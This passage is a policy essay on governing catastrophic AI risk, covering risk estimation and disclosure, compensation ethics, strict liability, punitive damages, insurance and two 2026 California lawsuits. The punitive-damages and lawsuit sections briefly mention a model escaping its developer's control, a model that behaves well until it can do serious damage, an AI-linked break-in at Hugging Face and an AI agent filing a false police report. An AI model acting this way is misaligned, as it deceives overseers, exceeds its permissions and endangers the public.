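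The existing estimates give the critics some support. In a survey of 1,321 AI researchers, estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power ranged from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such figures have no standard method behind them, and that each reflects a person's own view of matters such as how hard it will be to control AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the probability into four components and finds no sign that anyone has asked experts to estimate them.

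Agreement among risk estimates would not necessarily mean they were accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from much of the same writing, so their answers may be far from independent, and someone who saw only these figures could overestimate how well the risk is understood.

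*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the deeper difficulty that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. Doctors can give probabilities for a drug's side effects only once they know what the side effects are, which they usually do. An AI developer could estimate the risks of an epidemic and a cyberattack perfectly and still miss a disaster that nobody had thought of.

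Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a partial remedy based on American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes on a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium across the city. The proposal is for one team to write similarly detailed AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The separation matters because people who have just invented a disaster may overestimate its likelihood. The teams would then repeat the process to identify more possible disasters.

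*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urged the federal government to run an exercise like the Atlanta terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because the insurers estimated what the attack would cost but not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues also accept their method cannot remove the deep uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, have gone further in putting numbers on AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, divide it into measurable parts, estimate each part without AI, decide which test results would show that AI has made the attack easier, ask experts how much easier, and combine the answers. A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try an attack twice a year. An attack has three steps, which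 succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each successful attack costs its victims $50 million. The expected damage is

100 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) × $50 million = $100 million a year.

If a new model raises the chance of success at the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected damage triples to $300 million.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a range for each one, then have a computer draw thousands of random combinations to see how the results vary. Suppose that the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per attack could each be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the first estimate of $100 million could fall to $1.2 million or rise to $8.1 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so a typical range would be about nine times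 lower or higher than the first estimate, or $11 million to $900 million.

Publishing this wide range avoids the false precision of publishing the $100 million figure alone. The calculation also shows where better evidence would help most, and an expert who rejects the answer has to say which input she would change.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harm with which to check their models. Aviation regulators have much more. American regulators require that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and they can check such standards against the records of many aircraft. AI takeover is at the opposite extreme, with no record of attempts to count.

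Even for an AI takeover, a range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a society would accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from a new model, and informed estimates run from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Every estimate exceeds that limit, so the society can decide without settling which is right. If the estimates ran from one in a million to one in 100, the society would know that it needed better evidence before deciding.

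The reasons behind experts' estimates are also informative. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 20% because only the first trusts the company's filters, the company can test the filters. A developer that releases a model but refuses to give a figure has still made a judgement, because it is acting as if the risk were low enough. Critics who think any number misleads people should be allowed to say so in the disclosure, as Dr Osei does in the specimen.

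A larger danger is that developers will choose experts who agree with them. Developers should explain how they chose the panel and include known critics. The European code of practice lets companies express their risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, in numbers or in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is an open problem how to present such estimates so that people can use them without overlooking the uncertainty.

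The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described levels of increasingly complete risk assessment, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends for AI. At the first level, analysts identify the worst case, as operators of chemical plants do. At the fifth, they draw a family of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and how confident the analysts are. Experts could use the curves, but a range and a few sentences of explanation would serve most other readers better.

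### How people understand small probabilities

Many readers cannot make much use of a small probability on its own. In experiments published in 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman gave each of three groups a different probability that a fictional chemical plant would cause a death: one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. The groups were about equally worried, even though the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest. People distinguished between the risks only when the researchers supplied detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers. The public might likewise not notice if an AI developer reduced a risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

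Describing a risk in words can also mislead people. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from the United Nations' climate reports, in which "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 10%. Readers typically took it to mean a much higher chance. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers as well as the words.

The way a disclosure expresses a probability also affects how people judge the risk. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. 41% refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but 21% refused when told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The first wording may have made them picture 20 violent people. Neither form is neutral, so a developer that switches from percentages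 to "out of 100,000" from one year to the next could change how worried people are without changing the risk.

Scenarios can also mislead people, because a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates on average, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Similarly, people who read about a virus released in a particular airport may overestimate the chance of that event and overlook the other ways an epidemic could begin.

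A developer can avoid some of these problems by always using the same denominator and period, putting numbers beside words like "unlikely", and giving the chance of any epidemic before describing a particular one. Comparisons with familiar risks also help, but they can mislead. An American has roughly a one-in-8,500 chance of dying in a road accident in a given year. A developer could truthfully tell her that its model is less likely than that to kill her, without mentioning that it might kill everyone she knows at the same time.

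### What a developer may withhold

Some people want almost nothing withheld. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Under the plan, everyone could see roughly everything that any AI researcher could see. Such openness might work as part of an agreement that controlled what companies could build, but without one it would also help careless developers catch up.

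Developers have good reason to keep at least some technical details secret, because the details could help someone build a weapon or get past a safeguard. But they could use the same reason to hide almost any embarrassing finding. To limit this, a rule should require developers to publish how much harm a model could do, how likely that harm is and how well the safeguards work, and let them withhold only information that would substantially help someone cause the harm.

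The rule is easy to apply to Larkspur's filters. The company discloses that testers got past them 130 times but keeps the successful prompts secret. The rule would also work if a model helped beginners with a difficult laboratory technique. The developer could disclose that the beginners' success rate rose from 5% to 40%, but not name the technique.

Disclosing the size of the danger works less well when that information helps attackers, as the FBI argued about chemical plants, because attackers can learn from a warning which model to try. When the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can fix the problem before publishing. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker a fixed period, such as 90 days, before they publish. A similar deadline would stop an AI developer from putting off disclosure indefinitely because a repair is unfinished.

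If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot fix their copies. It should warn the government and hospitals quickly, but the rule does not settle how much to tell everyone else. Silence protects people only until attackers discover what the model can do. It also leaves the public unable to press for better defences, so the developer should not decide alone how long to stay silent.

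Trade secrets are another difficult case. Publishing a training method would not show anyone how to cause an epidemic, but it could help a rival build a more dangerous model sooner. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies send details of how they train their models only to governments. They would share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and with other developers that share their own. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap, because a technique for making a model behave well can also make it more capable. A reasonable compromise is to let companies keep their methods secret but not the results of their safety tests, even if bad results would drive away customers.

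Under the rule, fear of lawsuits does not justify withholding an estimate of the danger, because people need that information. The fear has some basis, though, since a company that has published a one-in-1,000 estimate cannot later claim that nobody foresaw the accident. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safer design before deciding against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to estimate its risks at all.

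Legislators could reduce this fear by barring plaintiffs from using a published estimate to prove that the developer was careless. American courts generally apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. The rule would deprive victims of important evidence against a company that put the chance of disaster at 10% and carried on. It should therefore cover only the estimate, so that victims could still use the test results and incident reports behind it. Developers that hide their estimates are still at risk, because a court can order them to hand over internal documents.

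### What the public, vetted experts and governments would see

| Reader | What they would see | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The public | All ten items in plain language, with test results | Raw evidence and dangerous details |
| Vetted experts | Test procedures, full results, internal reviews and monitoring records | Most training methods, and the freedom to publish everything they see |
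| The developer's government | Everything, including dangerous details and plans for future models | The freedom to discuss the most sensitive material with outsiders |

Kolt and colleagues propose that companies report to governments, other developers and independent experts. They do not include the public. Such reporting may be enough to help regulators do their job, but it would leave most of the people who bear the risk uninformed.

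Under the three-tier system, the bus driver could learn that Larkspur's filters missed 130 attempts, but she would have to rely on experts to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough. She also could not tell whether a secret detail would change her mind, which is the most serious loss for ordinary readers.

When a company withholds material from the public, vetted experts could partly make up for it by saying whether their conclusions depend on that material. METR had the right to do this when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. An expert could write that she had seen the withheld material and that it made her more worried, without revealing what it contained.

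These experts need to see much more than the public does. For an earlier review, Anthropic showed METR its internal review, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and five passages it had removed from the public report. But experts who sign a confidentiality agreement give up some of their freedom to argue in public, and may be unable to explain why they disagree with a colleague about a redacted result. A developer that chooses the experts can avoid the ones most likely to object, so an independent body should vet them.

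Kolt and colleagues say that a government agency needs four things to handle this information: good security, technical competence, the power to act on what it learns, and independence. An agency without them could leak a dangerous method, misread a test result, or do nothing. Even a good agency would have fewer experts to consult if it kept the information secret. If only a dozen officials may read how a model could help make a virus, they cannot ask most of the world's virologists whether they have understood it.

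Foreign governments would lose much more. Unless the developer's own government shared its information, officials in Malawi would know only what the public knows, even though their citizens could die in the same epidemic. To prepare, they would need to know what kind of disease to expect, how soon it might appear, and which tests, vaccines or protective equipment would help. The developer's government could tell them this without revealing how to make the virus.

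## Compensation for harm and for bearing risk

A government that knows what kind of epidemic to expect can prepare for it, but its citizens still bear a risk that a company created for profit. If they can't refuse or escape the risk, the company might at least pay them. It could pay the injured after a disaster, or everyone at risk beforehand.

### Nozick's test and the price of a right

Nozick gave the usual test for full compensation, which is that the person is no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. A builder who breaks a woman's window owes her the cost of the glass and something for the afternoon she spent waiting for the glazier. He has paid in full if the money leaves her as content as she would have been had he never broken the window.

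Nozick did not think that people may do anything to each other as long as they pay full compensation, partly because the person who pays would keep all the gain. Suppose a man would sell his field for anything above $100,000, and a company expects to make $1 billion from it. If the company needs his consent, he can bargain for a share. If it can take the field and pay him $100,000, he is only as well off as before and the company keeps the rest. A developer that fully compensated the public for a risk would likewise leave people no better off than if it had never built its model.

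Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid someone an ordinary activity because it is unusually dangerous when he does it must compensate him for the disadvantage. Nozick's example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The ban makes them safer, but he has to pay for taxis, so they owe him something. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours. On this principle, a public that banned frontier AI training would probably owe the developers little, because training frontier models is not part of ordinary life.

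The philosopher Peter Railton objected that if people may impose risks whenever they pay, compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* illustrates this with a bully who keeps violating another person's rights and pays in full every time, so that the victim's right becomes a fee the bully can choose when to pay.

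Hayenhjelm distinguishes repairing a loss from righting a wrong. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, a new bicycle replaces what Anderson lost but does not right the wrong of the theft. She compares members of the Bullingdon Club, a dining club for rich students, who reputedly wrecked restaurants year after year and paid generously for the damage, with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner all her seashells. Hayenhjelm thinks the child comes closer to righting the wrong, even though the seashells don't cover the loss, because her offer expresses regret and a wish never to do it again.

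A developer that pays for the risk from one model while it trains the next is more like the dining club. Hayenhjelm argues that nobody can pay as an apology for harm that hasn't happened yet, and concludes that payment in advance cannot by itself justify imposing a risk. It can still persuade people to consent, or make up for an unequal share of a burden that everyone has accepted. For example, a country that has agreed to build nuclear power stations might pay the people who live beside them. Payment helps even if she is right, since the bully's victim is better off with his medical bills paid.

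### A right to stop and a right to be paid

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways for the law to protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take or damage what you own must buy your permission at a price you accept, and you can refuse. Under a liability rule, they can go ahead without your permission if they pay a price a court sets. Calabresi and Melamed added that some rights are inalienable, meaning nobody may sell them. For instance, a person cannot sell herself into slavery.

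In a 1970 New York case, neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over its dust and vibrations. The court agreed that the plant was harming them. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000, so the judges let it keep running if it paid them that amount. One judge dissented, objecting that this licensed a continuing wrong.

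The majority's approach kept any one neighbour from holding out for millions of dollars. If everyone had a veto over AI, any of eight billion people could hold out in the same way. A liability rule lets AI development continue and still gives people some compensation.

But a liability rule works only if a court can value the loss and the company can pay for it. A surveyor could estimate how much the dust had lowered the value of the neighbours' land, but a catastrophe could kill the victims and ruin the company. A government with the right to stop a project on its people's behalf would not need a solvent company or the consent of eight billion people.

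### Paying before or after the harm

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* compares the two times at which a company could pay. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path. He and ten million people like him each face a one-in-a-million chance that debris from an aeroplane will severely injure them, so about ten of them will be hurt. Jeb loses an arm. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each injured person, or they could pay everyone at risk

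$500,000 × 0.000001 = $0.50

in advance and nothing afterwards. Either scheme costs about $5 million and gives Jeb equally good prospects before the accident, but it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his fifty cents.

One reply is that people under the flight path would fear being injured and left uncompensated, so they would insist on payment after any injury. Richard Endörfer, who wrote the paper, answers that the risk is tiny and the airlines could add a few cents to cover the fear. Another reply is that other people would have a duty to help Jeb anyway. They would certainly have to drive him to hospital, but it is less clear that they would have to replace his lost earnings.

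For injuries like Jeb's, paying afterwards is better because the money goes to those who need it. The advantages of paying in advance are that nobody has to prove who caused an accident, and that the company has to find the money while it can still decide not to take the risk.

### A company that owes more than it owns

Payment afterwards breaks down when the damage is far greater than the company's wealth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected damage is

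0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

The most a court could take from the company is everything it has, so it expects to pay

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million,

or 0.5% of the expected damage. The company's owners can lose their shares, but creditors cannot normally take their houses.

This also distorts the company's decisions about safety. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending $800 million. The public would be $50 billion better off on average, but the company would save only $250 million in expected payments, so it would lose money by making the investment. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to pay 10% of the damage, which is much better but still leaves most of the harm uncompensated.

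Law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point in the magazine Noema. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that built it, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead.

A promise to pay after extinction could not even deter a developer, which would never have to keep it. That leaves payment in advance.

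### Thirteen dollars each

American officials already put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation set at $13.2 million for 2023 and has since raised. This means roughly that a million people would together pay about $13 million to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of them, which would prevent one death on average. It is not the amount anyone would accept in return for certain death.

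Rounded to $13 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death comes to

$13,000,000 × 0.000001 = $13 per person,

or $104 billion for eight billion people. That is more than twice what the $50 billion company is worth. It could sell everything it owned and still afford to impose a risk of only about one in two million.

The same method gives absurd results for the risks that some AI executives describe. Compensating people for a 10% chance of extinction would cost $1.3 million per person, or $10.4 quadrillion in all, which is more than eighty times what the world produces in a year. People would probably want even more, because they ask for a higher rate when the risk is large. The method also compensates people only for the risk of their own death, not for the risk that their children die too.

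Whether everyone should get the same amount is open to question. Economists usually assume that the value of a statistical life rises with income, because poor people can spare less money for safety. If it rises in proportion, the value is $130,000 in a country where incomes are a hundredth of those in America, and compensation for a one-in-a-million risk there is 13 cents. In the 1990s, economists contributing to a United Nations climate report valued deaths in rich countries at least ten times as highly as deaths in poor ones, and delegates from India and other developing countries protested.

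Nozick's test could support the unequal payments. If 13 cents makes a poor farmer indifferent to the risk, she is no worse off by her own standards. But she asks for so little because she is poor, and a company that could pay her less would have a reason to put its most dangerous projects near people like her. Paying everyone $13 would remove that reason. It would also do the most good in poor countries, where $13 can be several days' income.

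A company would still have to get the money to people without bank accounts. It could instead pay for shared goods such as vaccine factories or hospital equipment, which would also make some catastrophes less deadly. But people who would have preferred cash, or who live far from a hospital, might not be fully compensated.

### What happened when the Swiss were offered money

Payment would be easier to defend if people accepted the risk in return for it. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in central Switzerland, where the government was considering a site for nuclear waste. They asked 305 residents whether they would vote to accept the site, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, with offers ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500, support fell to 24.6%.

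The size of the offer made no significant difference. When the researchers offered more money to people who had turned down the first amount, only one changed his mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who published the results in 1997, thought that many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, because the waste had to go somewhere. In their view, the offer of money turned this duty into a transaction, and residents were unwilling to accept the site for the amount offered. The researchers found little support for another explanation, that people took the large sums as a sign of danger, when they asked about it.

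Residents gave these answers to an interviewer and might have behaved differently if they had been offered real money. Voters in the canton rejected the site in 1995 and a revised plan in 2002.

The survey suggests that a company cannot assume payment will win support, but not that payment would halve support for frontier AI. The Swiss waste came from power stations that had supplied the whole country, whereas few people feel a civic duty to accept a risk from a private company's next model, so offering them money would destroy less goodwill. The Swiss could also say no. Someone who is paid $13 for a risk she cannot refuse has not consented to it, even if she is glad of the money.

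### Strict liability

Most proposals for AI would compensate people only after they are harmed, and try to make developers expect to pay more. In ordinary negligence cases, victims have to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner has to pay even if he bought the best cage available.

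In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. Developers would be strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations caused any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

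- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500;
- at least $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If several developers helped build the model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. Businesses that only use or distribute a model would be exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract. A company that let people download a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

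The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. This is a good reason for strict liability, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose a man releases a virus after consulting a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend who studied biology. He might have managed without the chatbot, and there is no way to find out. Courts could make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that the chatbot made the difference, so a 40% chance would mean paying 40% of the damages. But experts would disagree about the probability, and the developer would hold the records of what the chatbot told the man.

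Liability could also stop useful work. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring other people $10 billion in benefits, such as cheaper medicines, but cause $3 billion in expected harm. The world would gain a net $9 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and cancel the model. Governments could pay the developer for the benefits it cannot charge for, since excusing the harm would encourage dangerous models as well as useful ones. If the expected harm were $15 billion, cancelling the model would be the right decision.

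None of this helps with the $50 billion company, which still cannot pay $10 trillion.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

To address that problem, Weil proposes using punitive damages, extra payments that courts sometimes order to punish or deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil would use them to make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have led to something much worse, the developer would pay for both the accident and the larger risk it had taken. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

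Suppose a model escapes its developer's control for an hour and causes $10 million of damage. Investigators conclude that the same weakness would produce 10,000 such accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages would be

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

If every such accident led to the same payment, the developer would pay $10 trillion, on average, for each catastrophe it risked. It would then have a strong reason to fix the weakness after the first accident, or before it.

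The amount depends heavily on the figure of 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe, which nobody could measure. If there were only 100, each would cost $100 billion, and the developer would again owe more than it owned. Current American law also greatly limits punitive damages, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposals, acknowledges. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in this example the ratio is 100 to one.

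A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model to behave well until it can do serious damage. Weil acknowledges this danger and answers that damages should be highest for accidents that a developer can prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also concedes that liability is poorly suited to catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. Liability also could not cover the harm a company does by making its rivals hurry.

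Another drawback for people at risk is that the money would normally go to whoever sued. A firm that lost $10 million of equipment would collect more than $1 billion for a danger that everybody had faced. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages, and legislators could put that share into a fund for the public. Unless they do, the scheme would deter developers but leave most of the people they endanger uncompensated.

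In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing AI because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people and do not pay for them. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators had proper rules. Weil's argument is persuasive for accidents a company could afford. For extinction, liability depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts estimating the larger risk correctly, so relying on it alone would be unwise.

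### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, so that victims could be paid even if a developer went bankrupt. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the developers most likely to get ahead are those that most underestimate the danger, and that an insurance premium makes them pay for that danger now, whatever they believe. Insurers would also want to inspect what they were insuring.

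Insurance does not have to cover the whole loss to change a company's decisions. Suppose the $50 billion developer had to carry $200 billion of cover. With a 1% chance of disaster, the insurer would have to charge a premium of at least $2 billion. If the developer spent $800 million to halve the risk, and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall by $1 billion. The safety measure that lost money before would now pay for itself, even though the insurer would expect to pay only 2% of the $100 billion in expected damage.

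Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators buy private insurance and promised government money for losses beyond that coverage. Insurers formed a pool to share the risk.

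The industry has since replaced most of the government's money with its own. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Congress would decide how to handle any further losses. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left their homes.

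Trout proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce lawsuits. Liability would be capped well above what the companies could pay from their own money. Trout argues that insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

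The nuclear industry also shows how companies can police each other when one firm's accident would hurt them all. Trout describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspectorate, took warnings that a company's managers had ignored to its board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers that had to pay for each other's disasters might take a similar interest in their rivals' safety.

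Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap limits what victims can collect but not how much damage an accident can do. Japan's government has had to support the owner of the Fukushima plant, and compensation there has already reached several times the entire American fund. A cap is therefore a subsidy from the people at risk, who bear any damage above it.

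Insurers may also be less helpful with AI than with nuclear reactors. They have successfully priced the nuclear risk they cover, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that policy limits protect them from the worst losses. An insurer with a $200 billion limit has no more reason than a bankrupt developer to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. A reactor is also a known machine on a known site, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would even count as an AI incident. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

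These proposals work better together. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil combined strict liability with punitive damages and with insurance requirements that rise as a model becomes more dangerous. This combination could compensate the victims of a serious cyberattack and give developers a reason to prevent one. It would pay nothing to people who bear a risk of extinction but are never injured, unless part of the premiums or damages went to them in advance.

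### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

In November 2026, two groups of plaintiffs asked the San Francisco Superior Court to protect the public from frontier AI, but neither suit is mainly about compensation.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the first on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and lists later incidents, including a false report an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from researching such systems autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

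The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The nonprofits also quote the companies' executives on the danger, and these warnings may help their case.

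Under that law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, so being at risk is not enough. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the doctors were objecting to an insurer's existing policy. The companies can argue that the nonprofits chose to spend money on a catastrophe that has not happened.

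California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show such a loss. He sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with a right shared by the whole community, as a factory does when it pollutes a town's air.

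Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta also says nobody knows the full extent of the danger because OpenAI has not been open about it. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

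In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, both suits ask for a right to stop an activity. The nonprofits' request is much broader because it would halt new models from five companies, some of which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A judge who found their case sound might still hesitate to order that, as the New York judges hesitated to close a cement plant. Those judges could make the plant pay its neighbours instead. That alternative is not available here, because private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

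Bonta's suit could produce civil penalties, but those go to public bodies. A nuisance case can also end with a fund to remove the danger. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in Californian homes, after local governments sued them for public nuisance. A court could conceivably make OpenAI pay for defences against its own models in the same way.

As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either suit. If the nonprofits win, people in Malawi will be safer from these five companies without having received any money. But people there are not parties to the case, and the nonprofits could settle it without asking them.
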